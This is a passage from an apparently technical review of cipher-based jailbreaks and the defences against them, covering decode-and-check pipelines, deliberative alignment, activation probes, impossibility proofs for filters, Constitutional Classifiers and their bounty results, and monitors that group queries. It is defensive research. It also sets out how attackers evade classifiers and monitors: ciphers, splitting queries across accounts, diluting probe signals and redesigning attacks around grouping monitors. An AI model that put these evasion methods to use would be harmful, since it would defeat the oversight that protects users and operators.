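Whoever moves second has an advantage, which a simple game makes clear. Suppose a filter can block cipher A or cipher B, but not both. If the defender has to choose first, the attacker uses the other cipher and always succeeds. If the attacker has to choose first, the defender blocks that cipher and the attack always fails. In general, with s(d, a) as the success rate of attack a against defence d,

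min over d of [max over a of s(d, a)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of s(d, a)]

The left side is the success rate when the defender commits first, and the right side is the rate when the attacker does.

Academic retests end with the attack and give the defender no chance to respond. Developers of models with released weights are in the same position, because they can publish a safer version but people who downloaded the old one can keep it. The operator of a hosted model can respond after release by retraining a classifier, suspending an account or otherwise repairing the safeguard. A 90% attack success rate in a retest therefore means that the defence fails once an attacker has had time to study it, not that a hosted service would stay vulnerable to that attack. The operator first has to learn of the attack, though, and a classifier that misses it won't alert them.

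A developer can also repeat the cycle of attack and defence many times before release. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earn them for resisting while finishing their original tasks, so each side keeps adapting to the other. OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, and its developers say robustness is still far from solved.

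### Whether the attacker is realistic

A defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, because designs leak and attackers can work them out. This principle dates from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, and it is the standard reply to critics who object that these tests give attackers knowledge they would not have in practice. Cryptographers do allow one secret, a key that its owner can easily replace. Language model safeguards have no close equivalent, since retraining a classifier is much harder than changing a key.

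Nasr and colleagues' results support the reply. Their search already broke MELON in most scenarios without information about its design, and the competition's organisers did not tell participants which defences they might face.

The objection is stronger when it is about feedback. Nasr and colleagues' software had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, and their attacks on the two jailbreak defences used the model's probabilities for particular words. A hosted service can withhold both. Practising on a different model is a poor substitute for the real target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that attacks they had tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

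The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence against prompt injection, treats repeated access to the target as an extra capability and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The paper also reports an adaptive attack that made no progress in most set-ups, but does not treat this as evidence of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues oppose artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. This argument is weaker for limits on queries to a hosted model, because the operator can count the queries and cut them off. But the operator does not fully control the limit. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a study of attempts to copy models, points out that attackers can pay for more access or spread their queries across several accounts.

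In Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of coding scenarios with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of a hundred would have roughly halved the success rate, but the attacker would still have succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Such limits may be harder for jailbreakers to avoid, because failed attempts can get an account flagged, as happened during h4rm3l's search.

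## Defences that do not need to know the cipher in advance

The target model has to recover the meaning of a request before it can help, whichever cipher the attacker chooses. Some defences therefore let the target do the decoding and look for harm in the result, so they don't need to recognise each cipher. A developer can have the target write out the decoded request for a classifier to check, train the target to judge the request, or look for signs of harm in the target's internal activity.

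### Decoding the request and checking again

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (July 2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested a decode-and-check defence on two small open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It works as follows:

1. The target transcribes any text in an image and describes the rest in a sentence.
2. The target restates the whole request in plain language, under instructions not to answer it.
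3. A safety classifier reads the restatement and blocks the request if it looks harmful.
4. In a stricter version, the classifier also reads the text from before step 2, and the system blocks the request if either version looks harmful.

If the request passes, the target answers it in its original form. The defence needs no training and works with any classifier. It is also not limited to a fixed list of ciphers, because it can decode roughly what the target can.

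The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in 11 ways. Five rewrote the text, for example as Base64, formal logic or computer code, and six put it in an image. An attack counted as successful if any of the 11 disguises worked. For harmless requests they used OR-Bench-Hard, a collection that models tend to refuse by mistake, so the refusal rates below are much higher than a service would see in ordinary use. With no classifier, the attacks succeeded on 89% of requests to one target, Qwen2.5-VL, which refused 25.8% of the harmless requests on its own. Adding the defence to five classifiers gave these results for the same target:

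| Classifier | Attack success: classifier alone → with decoding → with re-check | Harmless requests refused, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% → 68% → 43% | 48% → 62% → 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% → 68% → 50% | 49% → 62% → 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% → 71% → 63% | 65% → 59% → 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% → 78% → 49% | 29% → 33% → 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% → 81% → 58% | 44% → 47% → 62% |

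Decoding alone had mixed effects, and none of the changes in attack success remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Decoding made Llama Guard 3 less effective. The classifier blocked 94% of harmful requests written as computer code, but only 21% once the target had restated the code in prose, which evidently removed something the classifier relied on. The re-check restored the original text and lowered attack success for every classifier on both targets, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests every time. No combination kept both attack success at or below 40% and refusals of harmless requests under 70%.

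The absolute attack figures may be too high, because the judge sometimes counts a failed attack as a success and these errors accumulate over 11 attempts, as in the MetaCipher tests. The comparisons between versions of the defence are more reliable, since the same judge scored them all. The pattern also held when the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 new requests.

In a further experiment with the image attacks, giving WildGuard a transcript raised the share of attacks it blocked from 9% to 92%, but also raised the share of harmless images it blocked from 0% to 69%. For Llama Guard 3, the share of attacks blocked rose by 70 percentage points and the share of harmless images blocked by only 9. The increase in blocked harmless images therefore depends heavily on how well the classifier judges the revealed text. A better classifier might get most of the benefit without blocking too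 many harmless images, although none of the five the researchers tried did so.

The image results do not carry over directly to ciphers because a text classifier cannot process images, but it can process enciphered text and may react to its odd appearance. Base64 was also the only conventional cipher in the study. More generally, a model's restatement loses detail. Transcripts of the images kept 79.6% of the important words in the original requests, while the decoded restatements kept 39.6%. A program that reverses a cipher exactly would lose nothing, but developers can only write one for a cipher they already know.

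The defence more than doubled the number of calls to the target model and nearly doubled the running time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also built three attacks aimed at the defence. The ones that evaded the re-check were weak even against an undefended model. The researchers did not test a classifier on the model's replies, which could catch some of the attacks that got through. Combining their defence with one that paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote cut attack success to 30%, but the model still refused 84% of harmless requests.

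### Training the model to judge what it decodes

In decode-and-check, one system decodes and another judges. Deliberative alignment, a training method for reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in December 2024, has the target model do both. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model test requests together with the relevant safety policy, and collects answers whose written reasoning refers to that policy. After filtering out poor answers, OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining answers, so the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the policies scores the answers.

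Having a model consult a written policy should help with mismatched generalisation, the gap between what pretraining and safety training cover. A model that learns only from examples of refusals has to infer the rule behind them, and may tie that rule to the kind of language in the examples. A written policy applies to what a request means, so if the model decodes the request in its reasoning and then consults the policy, it doesn't matter which cipher the attacker used.

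In OpenAI's main example, a user sends its o1 model a ROT13-encoded request for help hiding payments from the police and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its private reasoning, notes that the user seems to be trying to trick it, reviews the policy and refuses. The instruction not to print the message doesn't help the attacker, because the model can decode it in its reasoning without printing it in the reply.

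A single chosen example cannot show how often this happens. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. In outside tests, however, SEAL jailbroke o4-mini with both single and stacked ciphers, and o4-mini belongs to the o-series, for which OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment. The method evidently did not make o4-mini robust to ciphers, but we cannot tell how much it helped without a version of the model trained differently.

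The model can fail at either step. It may misread the cipher and judge the wrong request, or it may read the request correctly and still find an excuse to comply, for example by assuming that the user is a security researcher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied smaller models that learned this kind of reasoning from a stronger one. They remained less safe than the stronger model, and the paper traces their unsafe answers to the base model, the version before this training. If so, learning to reason about policy leaves some of the old behaviour in place, and an unusual input such as a cipher might bring it out.

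### Probes on the target's activations

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is a list of weights learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The developer blocks or reviews the exchange if the score passes a threshold.

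The detector that failed on ciphers inside Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard worked in much the same way, but those classifiers' activations may have contained no signal for it to detect. A probe on the target model reads the activations of the system that does the decoding. The target computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that it needs about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would need for the same job. The paper also found that a probe detects malicious inputs better if the developer adds a short instruction after the user's text, asking the model to classify that text, and reads the activations at the end of the instruction.

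Some of the most direct tests on ciphers come from research on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model on their own data. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could teach a model through such a service to answer enciphered harmful requests, using training data in which each item looked innocent. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) responded in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* with a benchmark called CIFR. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some for harmless tasks such as answering questions about proteins and others to converse in a cipher. They trained one probe on the activations of several copies together, then tested it on copies that used ciphers absent from its training.

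They compared the probe with three other monitors: a separate Claude model with instructions to watch for coded messages, the fine-tuned model itself with similar instructions, and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the share of enciphered harmful requests that each one detected:

| Monitor | New random alphabet | New way of hiding words in verse | New cipher family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
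| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe's clear advantage was on the verse, which hides a message in ordinary-looking lines of poetry. The two language models told to look for codes did slightly better than the probe on easily recognisable ciphers, but made more mistakes on several of the sets without ciphers, where the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

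The probe's success on the new family is weaker evidence than it looks, because that family consisted of a single cipher built on a familiar principle. The cipher replaces letters with positions in a grid, and Youstra and colleagues describe it as another simple substitution cipher. The probe's training had already included random alphabets and a cipher that replaces characters with numbers.

It is also unclear whether the probe detected harmful content or just enciphered text. All the enciphered requests in the test were harmful, because the researchers did not define harmless uses for a model that a customer had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher. A probe that only recognised enciphered text would have scored just as well. Such a probe might be acceptable on a fine-tuning service, where few customers have a good reason to teach a model a secret alphabet, but in a general chatbot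 it would block people who use Base64 for ordinary work.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a probe can detect the harm itself. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on text in five ciphers, some that replace letters and some that reorder them. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful exchange a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

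The probe's AUROC was about 60% when the model could not read the ciphers. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe reached up to 98.85% without being retrained, close to its 99.90% on plain text. If the probe had reacted only to the text's odd appearance, teaching the model to read the ciphers would not have made a difference. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that probes trained on plain text detected enciphered harm only in models that had learned the cipher.

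A probe fails when the target model cannot read the cipher, but then the model cannot give much help either. As the model learns to read more ciphers, the probe should become able to detect harm in them too, while a separate classifier has to learn to read them on its own.

Youstra and colleagues' results partly disagree. Their probe did poorly on unseen ciphers when trained only on plain text, and much better when they added a single cipher family to its training. The two groups used different models, data, kinds of probe and measures. The difference in measures could explain part of the gap, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks exchanges, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. If a cipher lowered the scores of all exchanges by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but a threshold set on plain text would miss many harmful exchanges.

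Neither group tested the ciphers that jailbreak frameworks usually rely on, which the model either knows already or learns from the prompt. Fine-tuning can make a model fluent in a cipher, whereas a model that learns one from examples in the prompt decodes it less well and may represent the meaning of the text less clearly. Probes might therefore do worse against bijection learning than against a fine-tuned model.

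### Detecting the act of enciphering

Another kind of probe detects whether text is encoded, regardless of what it means. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that an attacker had tricked into leaking passwords in disguised form. They trained probes on eight kinds of encoding and tested them on a ninth, repeating this until each kind had been held out once. Across eight small open models, the average AUROC was between 97.5% and 100%. The nine kinds ranged from letter shifts to messages hidden in the choice of synonyms, so this was a harder test of transfer than CIFR's, which used a single new family.

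Performance was lower in 126 more realistic scenarios. The encoding probe alone reached an AUROC of 67.7%, and the full monitor, which also checked for signs that the model was about to encode something, reached 91.8%. On harmless encoding tasks, the monitor's false positive rate was 0% with Qwen 7B, 18.8% with Mistral 7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Revankar and colleagues attribute this variation to the models, some of which seem to represent harmless and covert encoding in the same way. A developer would therefore have to test such a monitor on each model before relying on it.

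### Whether an attacker could evade a probe

The CIFR study did not test adaptive attacks, and He, Sel and colleagues say they evaluated their probe under a largely static threat model. They suggest that an attacker who knew about the probe could pad a request with harmless material to dilute the signal. Bailey and co-workers reduced some activation monitors' detection rate for harmful exchanges from 100% to 0%. An attacker with only black-box access would find this harder, because they cannot see the activations they need to change.

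Two findings favour the defender. Revankar and colleagues tried to suppress the encoding signal with automated optimisation and 120 hand-designed trials, and every attempt that succeeded also garbled the encoded text. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the models were small and the researchers were testing their own defence. Youstra and colleagues found that models represent harm in many separate ways. They repeatedly removed the pattern their probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left, and the first 100 probes were all nearly perfect. An attack that hides one pattern may therefore leave others for a second probe to find, but an attack could still evade any single probe by avoiding the pattern it uses.

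False positives limit what a probe can do by itself. In an invented example, a service handles a million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, and a probe detects 90 of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 10,090 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. He, Sel and colleagues' probe reduces such errors by requiring several passages to look suspicious, but it still has trouble with long technical conversations between professionals. A developer can use a probe as a first check that takes little compute and send whatever it flags to a slower classifier, provided that classifier can also read the cipher.

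Developers can also change the activations instead of only reading them. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the model spreads its attention while generating a response, compared with while processing the prompt. When the spread stays unusually high, the method dampens one layer's contribution. It does not need a learned pattern for harm. On three open models, it stopped more jailbreaks on average than seven other defences and refused fewer harmless requests. The tests covered seven kinds of jailbreak and did not focus on ciphers.

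### The proof about hidden meanings

People often take two sets of mathematical results to mean that no filter can stop ciphers. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that must decide whether the meaning of a model's output is allowed. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. They also treat an enciphered text as forbidden whenever the user can recover a forbidden original from it.

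A small example gives the shape of the argument. Suppose a model has only four possible replies, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. The user may have told the model to swap A and D, so when the filter sees A, it cannot rule out that A stands for D. The same is true of B and C. A filter that must never let D through in any form has to block everything. In general, if Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set of texts that the filter allows, then

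P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so the filter must allow either nothing or everything.

The proof is sound, but its standard is far stricter than any developer's. It requires the filter to block a reply about soup because some cipher could turn a forbidden text into that reply. A practical filter can take into account how likely it is that the reply hides such a text. It may also have more information than the proof allows, since an exchange classifier receives the prompt in which the user explained the cipher.

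Glukhov and colleagues do not extend this proof to prompts. For prompts that contain programs, they cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what every program will do. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where defenders routinely accept that filters are imperfect and add access controls and user monitoring.

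The models of 2023 made frequent mistakes, so it was unrealistic to assume that a model could apply any transformation. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a tool for running code could do so. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported an attack in which the model's code tool decrypted the text only after the initial safety scan.

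### The proof about faster filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model and cannot see the model's internals. The theorem assumes that harmless prompts vary widely and that there are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

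The idea is that an attacker can hide a request behind a calculation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not. Let G be a source of harmless prompts. The theorem states that there is some model M′ and some source of harmful prompts G′ such that, for every filter F that is much faster than M′,

Pr[F blocks a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[F blocks a prompt from G]

If the filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it blocks only about 1% of the harmful ones, however well its developer trained it. In further theorems, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the attacker and the model share a secret or if the model has a public encryption key.

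The theorem proves that some such model exists, not that every model is vulnerable in this way. Ball and colleagues call the model in their proof contrived, since they designed it to find and follow hidden instructions. They defend the result by noting that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but it does not show that any deployed chatbot has this weakness.

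### What the proofs leave open

Both proofs concern the worst case. Under their assumptions, they rule out an external filter that catches every possible disguise, but they do not show how difficult a practical attack is. A filter can still defeat letter shifts by trying them all. The difficulty of a real attack depends on how many attempts the attacker needs, how much the cipher reduces the model's accuracy, and whether the developer suspends the attacker's account first. Researchers have to measure these by experiment.

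Ball and colleagues' main theorem also depends on the filter being faster than the model. The decode-and-check defence avoids this condition by having the target itself decode the request, which is partly why it needs so much computation. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses the target's, and the theorem does not cover it because it reads the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety on their own. Their proof does not show whether checks inside the model will work.

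A separate theorem in the same paper covers output filters with more computing power than the model. It applies where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as with a business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out. Where harm is easy to recognise, according to the paper, an output filter is simple to build. A good classifier would recognise many dangerous answers in plain language. If the answer is in an unfamiliar cipher, though, the classifier needs a translation first, and the model that wrote the answer may be the only system that can provide one.

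## Constitutional Classifiers and monitoring across many queries

Most safety classifiers judge each query by itself. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as the strongest published examples. Sharma and colleagues introduced them in January 2025, and a year later Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that needs much less compute. Attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past both, and ciphers were among their most successful methods.

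### From written rules to a trained classifier

The name refers to a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. Anthropic turns the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without training to refuse writes requests covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
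2. Software rewrites these examples without changing their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all of this, together with ordinary harmless requests.

The rewriting matters most for ciphers because it trains the classifier on many forms of the same harm. Sharma and colleagues' published list of training rewrites does not name ciphers, but they withhold some details for security. They say their test set, which includes ciphers, shares some rewriting methods with the training data, so the training probably covered some encodings. In their experiments, classifiers generally detected more jailbreaks when trained with more rewriting methods. More training data and larger classifiers also improved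 detection.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. During training, it therefore predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

plus a term that rewards correct prediction of the next token. Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the chance that y is 1. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty of −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so it grows as the estimate moves away from the truth.

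### The prototype test

Anthropic first tested a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, since both came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to attack the system, and an estimated 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

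No participant found a universal jailbreak. The researchers counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer. By that measure, none of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model's answer, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant obtained answers to more than six across all their reports.

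Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than on weaknesses in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

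To connect these results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of independent steps. They assume that an attacker as good as their best participant gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and partial information at the rest. On that assumption, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a technique that works only sometimes leaves some steps of a long project unanswered. But success at one step may not be independent of success at another, and a persistent attacker can retry a failed question with another jailbreak.

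The classifiers reduced harmful answers much more than the model's safety training did. On a random sample of prompts from the test, an unrestricted model gave harmful answers to about 16%, and the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low because many participants had changed the questions so much that even an unrestricted model's answers were of little use.

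The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any company's chatbot. It showed that a very strict classifier can resist skilled attackers for a long time.

### A usable version and the public challenge

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They tested this version on jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Software generated these by combining known jailbreaks with changes to the text, including ciphers and translation, as h4rm3l does. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the jailbreaks targeted classifiers specifically, but none adapted during the test, so the 4.4% figure does not cover attackers who adjust to the defence.

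This version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase is small enough to be due to chance, though it was more noticeable on harmless questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a separate week-long public challenge in which people tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

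Some participants used ciphers and other encodings to get past the output classifier, and these were among the most successful strategies. Others replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have updated them as soon as it noticed a weakness. The result is still a better guide to a deployed system than the prototype's perfect record, because some of the prototype's strength came from refusing so much.

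### Judging the reply together with the request

The success of ciphers against the output classifier is not surprising, since that classifier received only the reply. In effect, it estimated

P(harmful | reply)

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in January 2026 instead estimates

P(harmful | prompt and reply)

A classifier that reads the prompt as well as the reply can have a decisive advantage on enciphered text. In bijection learning, for example, the prompt has to teach the target model a new alphabet, so it contains the key to the reply. The classifier can use that key instead of having to break the code. When the reply uses code words, such as food flavourings that stand for chemicals, a classifier that reads only the reply may have nothing to decode.

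The exchange classifier reads the prompt and then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a new training method, because their input classifier had already learned to block attempts to set up a code and worked well when they gave it the reply too. Seeing the reply also made it better at catching requests that an attacker had split into pieces across a long text, because the pieces often resemble a cipher once the model starts to reassemble them.

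A classifier may fail to decode a cipher even when it has the key. The exchange classifier was based on a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and guarded the much more capable Opus 4. In Zhu and colleagues' later tests on newer Claude models, several complex ciphers still evaded the exchange classifier more than half the time.

### A cheaper system with a probe in front

The first exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by using two stages. A smaller classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which can block it. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't lead to a refusal. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering,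 since the updated large classifier used three times less even without the first stage.

For a further saving, the final system uses a probe on the target model's activations as its first stage. The probe's training had to solve a problem with judging unfinished answers. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same polite sentence. If training penalises every token equally, the probe learns to give that sentence a 50% chance of leading to harm. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens where the probe's score was high:

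weight of token k ∝ exp(z_k)

where z_k is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the harmless opening has almost no effect on training. Averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping an innocent answer.

If the probe's score for an exchange passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines it too, and the system combines the two scores:

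final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. This could help with ciphers, since the probe draws on the target's decoding of the text, though Cunningham and colleagues did not report results for ciphers separately. But if a cipher keeps the probe's score low, the second classifier never examines the exchange.

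The researchers trialled the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, alongside the live service. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to computation. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

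The table compares all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
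| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers. It received about a quarter of the attempts and had two of the 15 vulnerabilities found across both systems. If both had been equally easy to break, and each vulnerability equally likely to turn up at any attempt, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. By the same calculation, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different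 models, though the researchers doubt this had much effect.

Anthropic's comparison of refusal rates also uses a favourable baseline. It describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. The drop is only about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries the system correctly refused, so the share of queries wrongly refused may be lower.

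Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a test does not mean that none exists. Participants in Anthropic's rewards programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why so many queries invite monitoring

A classifier that judges each exchange separately keeps no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can keep making small changes until they run out of accounts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the automated search of the same name, which Zhu and colleagues included in their study, beat Constitutional Classifiers using about $330 and 660,000 queries.

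The $330 figure excludes months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with help from the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute's accounts were also exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated alarms would probably have ended the search. The Institute concludes that classifiers for single exchanges need support from what it calls batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

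Simply counting blocked queries can reveal a lot. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless queries, and these errors fall on users at random. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries can expect 0.5 blocks, and the chance of five or more is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 6,000. An attacker who had only 2% of 1,000 queries blocked would have 20 blocks and stand out clearly. This works against ciphers too, because the count doesn't depend on reading the queries that got through. Real errors do not fall at random, though. A chemist may trigger the classifier every day, so a high count is a reason to look at an account more closely and not proof of an attack.

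The query count is also less useful if the attacker has many accounts. An attacker who spreads 660,000 queries over 1,000 accounts sends only 660 from each, so a monitor needs some other way to connect the accounts.

### Grouping similar queries

One way to monitor across many queries is to group them by content, regardless of account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor to catch hackers who split a cyberattack across many accounts so that each part looks innocent. They cite a real campaign against about thirty targets, which Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

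Sabolić and colleagues adapted the monitor to catch automated searches for jailbreaks. Their version works as follows:

1. An ordinary classifier judges each query separately.
2. Another model converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software adds the query to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
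4. When a group reaches a set size, a second language model reads a sample of its queries together and decides whether they amount to an attack.
5. If they do, the system blocks that group, including every later query that falls into it.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The software compares each new query only with the average of each group, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier query. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic because it seldom needed the second language model.

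Sabolić and colleagues ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. The figures show how many requests each attack got past the safeguards:

| Attack | Each query judged separately | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt | 80% | 9% |

Both attacks send many versions of the same request, so most of their queries fall into a few groups. Once the system blocks those groups, the attacker gets the same refusal every time and can't tell which changes help. But attacks that the researchers redesigned to account for the monitor succeeded on up to 100% of requests.

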